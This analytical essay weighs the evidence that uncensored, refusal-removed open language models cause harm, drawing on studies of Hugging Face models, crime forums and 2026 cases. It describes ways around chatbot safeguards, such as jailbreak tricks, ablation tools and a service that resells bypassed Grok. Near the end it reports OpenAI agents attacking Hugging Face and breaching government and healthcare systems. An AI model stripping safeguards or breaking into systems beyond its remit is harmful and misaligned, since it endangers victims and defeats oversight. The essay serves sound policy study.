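Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by saying that nobody had identified a concrete harm, and people who publish uncensored text models can still make a similar defense. Researchers and journalists have repeatedly shown that these models answer dangerous questions. They have also found criminals advertising such models and asking about them, but far less evidence of victims.

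Demonstrations are easy to produce but are weak evidence of harm. The Insider relayed a Financial Times test in which modified versions of Meta's and Google's models answered questions about poisons and produced code for stealing credit card details. The test confirms that the models no longer refused such requests, but it doesn't establish that anyone has stolen a card number this way.

### Where researchers found the models in use

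*Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for misuse outside the laboratory. The study gathered 17,104 text models listed on Hugging Face on 1 July 2025 and had to work out which ones would answer harmful requests. Installing and testing them all would have taken too long, so it mapped which models were made from which others and what text was used to fine-tune them. It started with 2,436 models whose descriptions made their status clear, half of them uncensored, then trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and related models.

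The program flagged 11,598 models as uncensored. To check the labels, the researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 flagged models and 22 others. The flagged models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for the others, so the labels are informative.

However, the study counts any model without effective safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is the French company Mistral's own release, so the abstract's figure of over 19 million downloads for one model is not evidence about hobbyists. By the study's figures, seven releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, the group Leahy co-founded, account for about 40% of all downloads of models counted as uncensored.

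The researchers then searched for products and projects that used the flagged models.

| Where they looked | What they searched | What they found | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories of AI websites | 853 sites advertising uncensored services | 52 sites | Adult role-play (37), unrestricted chat (15), hacking help or malicious code (10), adult stories (8); some sites offered several |
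| GitHub | 1,045 projects that came up in searches for the models' names | 229 projects | Mostly harmless purposes; the study classes 14 as malicious, all for role-play or stories |
| Three hacking forums | 16,106 listings | 32 listings | 20 promoted a product and 12 gave advice on building one |

The count of 52 websites is a minimum, because the researchers could identify the models behind only 65 of the 188 sites that looked relevant. But the study's definition of a malicious service includes erotic role-play and adult fiction, which are legal in many countries when they involve only adults. Without those services, the evidence of crime consists of ten websites and 32 forum listings. Even some of the hacking sites may serve people who test security with the owner's permission.

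The study comes closest to connecting a hobbyist's model with serious wrongdoing in the case of Muah.AI, a website that offers erotic role-play and had over 14,000 active users. The site ran compressed copies of two models from Dolphin, the series that Hartford began. 404 Media reported that hacked data from the site included prompts describing child sexual abuse. The site forbids such prompts and had started to remove them, but the researchers saw users looking for ways around the ban. The study doesn't identify which model received the abusive prompts, and Muah.AI also offered GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 on its more expensive plans.

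### What criminals say about them

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) asked in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* whether criminals find such tools useful. They searched cybercrime forums for AI-related words and collected 97,895 discussions begun between November 2022 and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

Forum members often asked for free access to chatbots sold as having no limits, and speculated at length about how these would change hacking. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them to learn hacking or build working tools. People claiming to have developed one much-publicised product admitted it was just a chatbot without restrictions. They said anyone could get the same results from GPT-J, the free model Kilcher used.

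This is plausibly because beginners can already get ready-made attack programs on the forums, and skilled programmers mostly want help with ordinary code, which an ordinary chatbot will provide.

Safeguards on commercial chatbots worked better than the researchers had expected. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that tricks for getting past refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open models, where tricks keep working because no company can patch the user's copy, but they found these models slower and much less useful. So refusals seem to hinder criminals, and until recently the weakness of open models limited what anyone gained by removing refusals from them.

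The researchers later extended their sample to July 2026. The main change was that many forum members had started using Anthropic's Claude, mostly for routine programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools without expertise.

All of this evidence comes from forums anyone can join. Closed groups and professional gangs may behave differently, and someone with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods have usually led to guides and tools for sale on these forums, and that they would expect the same here. That is a good argument about hacking as a trade, but it is less convincing about a lone stalker or terrorist, who has nothing to sell.

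The two studies differ in tone more than in findings. One mainly counted the available uncensored models and calls their scale alarming. The other looked for signs that such models helped and advises policymakers not to panic. The 32 relevant listings out of 16,106 are consistent with both studies.

### The cases from 2026

According to an NPR report that WYSU carried, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a pro-ISIS user who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on Trump Tower. If the claim is true, it is evidence that the user is very dangerous, but NPR doesn't say which model the person used or whether its answers were correct.

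Weidmann's program was recommended on a crime forum, which shows that would-be fraudsters know about it, but not that anyone received a scam call. NPR also found several X accounts whose owners said they had used ablated models to generate pornography.

According to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026), the security company Sophos found an advertisement in August for Luciferus, a chatbot marketed to criminals for $35 to $75 a month. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the seller built it on Alibaba's Qwen. When its researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, the chatbot produced one, but they did not run it. They couldn't verify the advertisement's other claims, and the report identifies no victims.

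NPR mentions no arrest or prosecution in any of its cases. A conviction would be better evidence than a boast or an advertisement, since a court would have examined what the defendant did. But courts may rarely have reason to establish which model a criminal used.

### Why local use leaves so little trace

A company that runs a chatbot can record what people ask, but nobody can collect such records from models on private computers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggests that almost all use of uncensored models was local in October 2025. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to other companies' models, and found one uncensored model among 529.

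Download counts are a poor substitute for records of use, since they don't measure how many people have a model. Some repositories hide their counts or have none, and Hugging Face can't count copies that people get elsewhere. About a third of the models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* flagged were also on at least one of five smaller hosts.

The results of misuse don't show which model was used either. A pensioner who receives a persuasive fraudulent email can't tell whether a person, ChatGPT or an uncensored Qwen wrote it. Police who seize the sender's laptop may find a model on it, but they can usually prove fraud without showing how the sender wrote the message.

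Investigators struggle even when a company holds the records. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) describes several cases in which people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexual images of real women, and police could not identify or prosecute suspects. The victims knew which tool the suspects had used and which company to ask, but they reported that X had left requests for information unanswered, and some suspects were anonymous or overseas.

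A short list of known cases is poor evidence that ordinary fraud and harassment are rare, because much of the harm could go unnoticed. To use arbitrary numbers, if criminals defrauded 1,000 people with uncensored models, and investigators had a one in 1,000 chance of tracing each fraud to the model, there would be a 37% chance that they traced none of them.

The lack of known cases is better evidence about catastrophes than about smaller harms. If somebody killed hundreds of people with help from a chatbot, investigators would search that person's computers thoroughly and the public would probably hear about it. No such case is known, which suggests that none has happened, though this is weaker evidence about what will happen with more capable models.

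### Benefits by the same standard

Defenders of uncensored models also rely on uses that nobody has measured. Hunter's example, that police could use the models to simulate terrorist attacks, is hypothetical and deserves no more weight than a claim about what a terrorist could do with them.

The benefit to research on refusals is the best documented, because it produces published papers, such as the tests of how ablation affects reasoning and betting. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected the answers of uncensored models into a test set for other researchers. But scientists can make edited models themselves and share them with colleagues, so this work doesn't require anyone to publish thousands of them. Public release matters most to independent researchers who lack the skill or computing power to make their own.

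Security research is harder to assess, because the same model can count as both a benefit and a harm. The company WhiteRabbitNeo publishes models for testing computer defences. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists its website among malicious services, and Hughes and colleagues found people asking for it on crime forums. Some of its customers have presumably fixed weaknesses that a criminal would have exploited, but no one seems to have counted them.

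Many people want uncensored models for fiction. Developers advertise 2,369 of the flagged models for adult storytelling and 3,446 for role-play. Private use is hard to trace, whether by a novelist improving a murder scene or by a fraudster, so its benefits are as easy to underestimate as its harms.

Some benefits have little to do with removing refusals. Most of the 229 GitHub projects had harmless purposes, such as processing documents or running a voice assistant, and many could probably have used an ordinary open-weight model. Hughes and colleagues used one themselves, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to sort forum posts on their own machines so that sensitive data never left their control. About 80% of the discussions the model picked out were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category.

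### Would someone else have released it?

A publisher can accept that uncensored models do some harm and still deny having added to it. Whether the publisher did depends on counterfactual harm, which is harm that would not have happened if the publisher had not released the model.

Suppose one person decides not to publish a model, but 20 others could publish an equivalent, and each has a 10% chance of doing so within three months. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If their releases come at a steady rate, the first person's decision delays the model by about six weeks on average. If people would use the model for a year before something better replaced it, that delay prevents about an eighth of its total use.

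The argument that someone else would have released a similar model anyway is often fair. Salesforce published a model like GPT-2 about a month after Gokaslan and Cohen did, and dozens of accounts may compete to uncensor a popular new model. The argument is much weaker for a model that few others care about, such as the OLMo model that Young released in edited form.

The 88% also depends on the 20 people deciding independently. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that a shared worry stops all of them, and otherwise each has a 20% chance of publishing. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls to 49%. A publisher who knows that others are active, but not whether they share a worry about this particular model, can easily expect a replacement to appear sooner than it would.

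A delay can be useful even when a release is certain. Six weeks can give software companies time to fix a weakness and hosts time to prepare a policy. OpenAI made this argument for its staged release of GPT-2, although it reported no strong evidence that the model had been misused.

If each of the 21 people publishes because the others would have, every one of them can claim to have made almost no difference. The 10% figure depends on how many people accept this reasoning. If disapproval halved each person's chance of publishing to 5%, the chance that at least one of the other 20 publishes would fall from 88% to 64%. At 1% each, it would be 18%.

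The excuse that an equivalent model would have appeared within weeks also reduces the credit a publisher can claim, because novelists and security researchers would have had that model too. Hartford and Weidmann can't fairly say both that their releases gave people an important freedom and that they changed nothing.

Early examples also make later releases more likely. PewDiePie, one of YouTube's best-known creators, used Weidmann's program to remove refusals from a small Qwen model, according to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*. He said that he drew the line at harm to oneself or others and that, on his lawyer's advice, the model was not designed to give dangerous instructions. Tom's Hardware found the model's actual limits unclear. He might have learned to do this some other way, but Weidmann had made it much easier. Someone who publishes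 such a tool can't treat other people's 10% as fixed, because the tool raises it.

Criminals can get uncensored AI without a hobbyist's help. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports research by the security company ThreatDown on Kriminal, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. Its operators bypass Grok's restrictions and resell access to it. Such substitutes reduce the harm that a hobbyist's uncensored model adds, but they don't eliminate it, because Grok's owner can still fix the weakness or close the account.

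### What changes as open models improve

The forum members who found open models too weak may soon have ones that are strong enough. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data to put the gap across abilities in general at four to eight months.

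Someone who uncensors a leading open model in 2026 releases a much more capable model than WizardLM-Uncensored was in 2023. Even if the gap between open and closed models stopped shrinking, open models would keep improving as fast as closed ones. Three years without a known disaster is therefore largely evidence about weaker models, and the same applies to repeats of ChaosGPT.

The gap between closed and open models also gives defenders time. Security researchers told NPR that companies can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have open models that are as capable. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that the gap has narrowed, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. AISI also found the open models much cheaper to run.

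Hobbyists may matter less than these figures suggest. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model set a new record among open-weight models on offensive hacking tasks, and that its safeguards did not block those tasks. A hobbyist who removed its remaining refusals would add little to the danger from hacking, because the model Moonshot released would already help. The largest open models may also need rented computing, so a person with an ordinary laptop will usually run a weaker model.

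A weaker model can still contribute to an attack. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed they could develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by combining an uncensored model with a more capable one that still had its restrictions.

### What filtering the training data can prevent

Filtering a dangerous subject out of a model's training data can limit its ability in that subject even after a hobbyist removes its refusals. This probably matters most in biology. AISI's December report found that the leading models already outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. If the general gap of four to eight months between leading and open models applied there, open models would have reached that level by August 2026. Filtering is one way for developers to keep open models below that level in the most dangerous subjects while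 improving them in others.

Filtering training data can't do much about fraud, harassment or propaganda, which require little more than fluent writing. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because programmers need to understand a weakness to repair it. Someone who finds the removed documents elsewhere can give them to the model, and filtering a new model's data doesn't affect the models people have already downloaded. Some knowledge that could help an attacker is also useful in medicine, so removing it can make a model less useful there. Developers therefore have to choose narrow subjects to filter and accept that most of the misuse described above would continue.

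### Hobbyists beside companies

Hobbyists did not cause the most serious agent incidents documented in 2026. In August, OpenAI and the research organisation METR described a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the main host for uncensored models. *Who's responsible when AI goes rogue* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Independent Florida Alligator, summarises further incidents that OpenAI reported in September. OpenAI's agents had bypassed security measures on US government websites and hacked an Australian national healthcare database. Australian officials said the breach exposed no personal information and did not affect the healthcare system. OpenAI shelved the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

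MJ Rathbun, the most harmful hobbyist agent described here, published a false and insulting article about one volunteer. Companies also play a large part in everyday misuse. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment, especially of women, more urgent than AI-assisted hacking, and say that mainstream platforms and tools enable most of it. A policy aimed only at hobbyists would not address the worst agent incidents or much of the harassment.

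The comparison isn't entirely fair to companies. OpenAI can search its own records and faces pressure to publish what it finds. A hobbyist whose agent broke into a server might never notice, or might not report it. A break-in as large as the one at Hugging Face would probably become public because the victim would report it, but smaller ones might not. The public record therefore probably understates what hobbyists' agents have done, by an unknown amount.

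Companies also run stronger models than hobbyists can obtain, which may explain much of the difference in damage. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind in hacking, hobbyists will soon be able to run agents about as skilled as those in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI could decide not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, but no company will be able to withdraw the open-weight models that hobbyists use.
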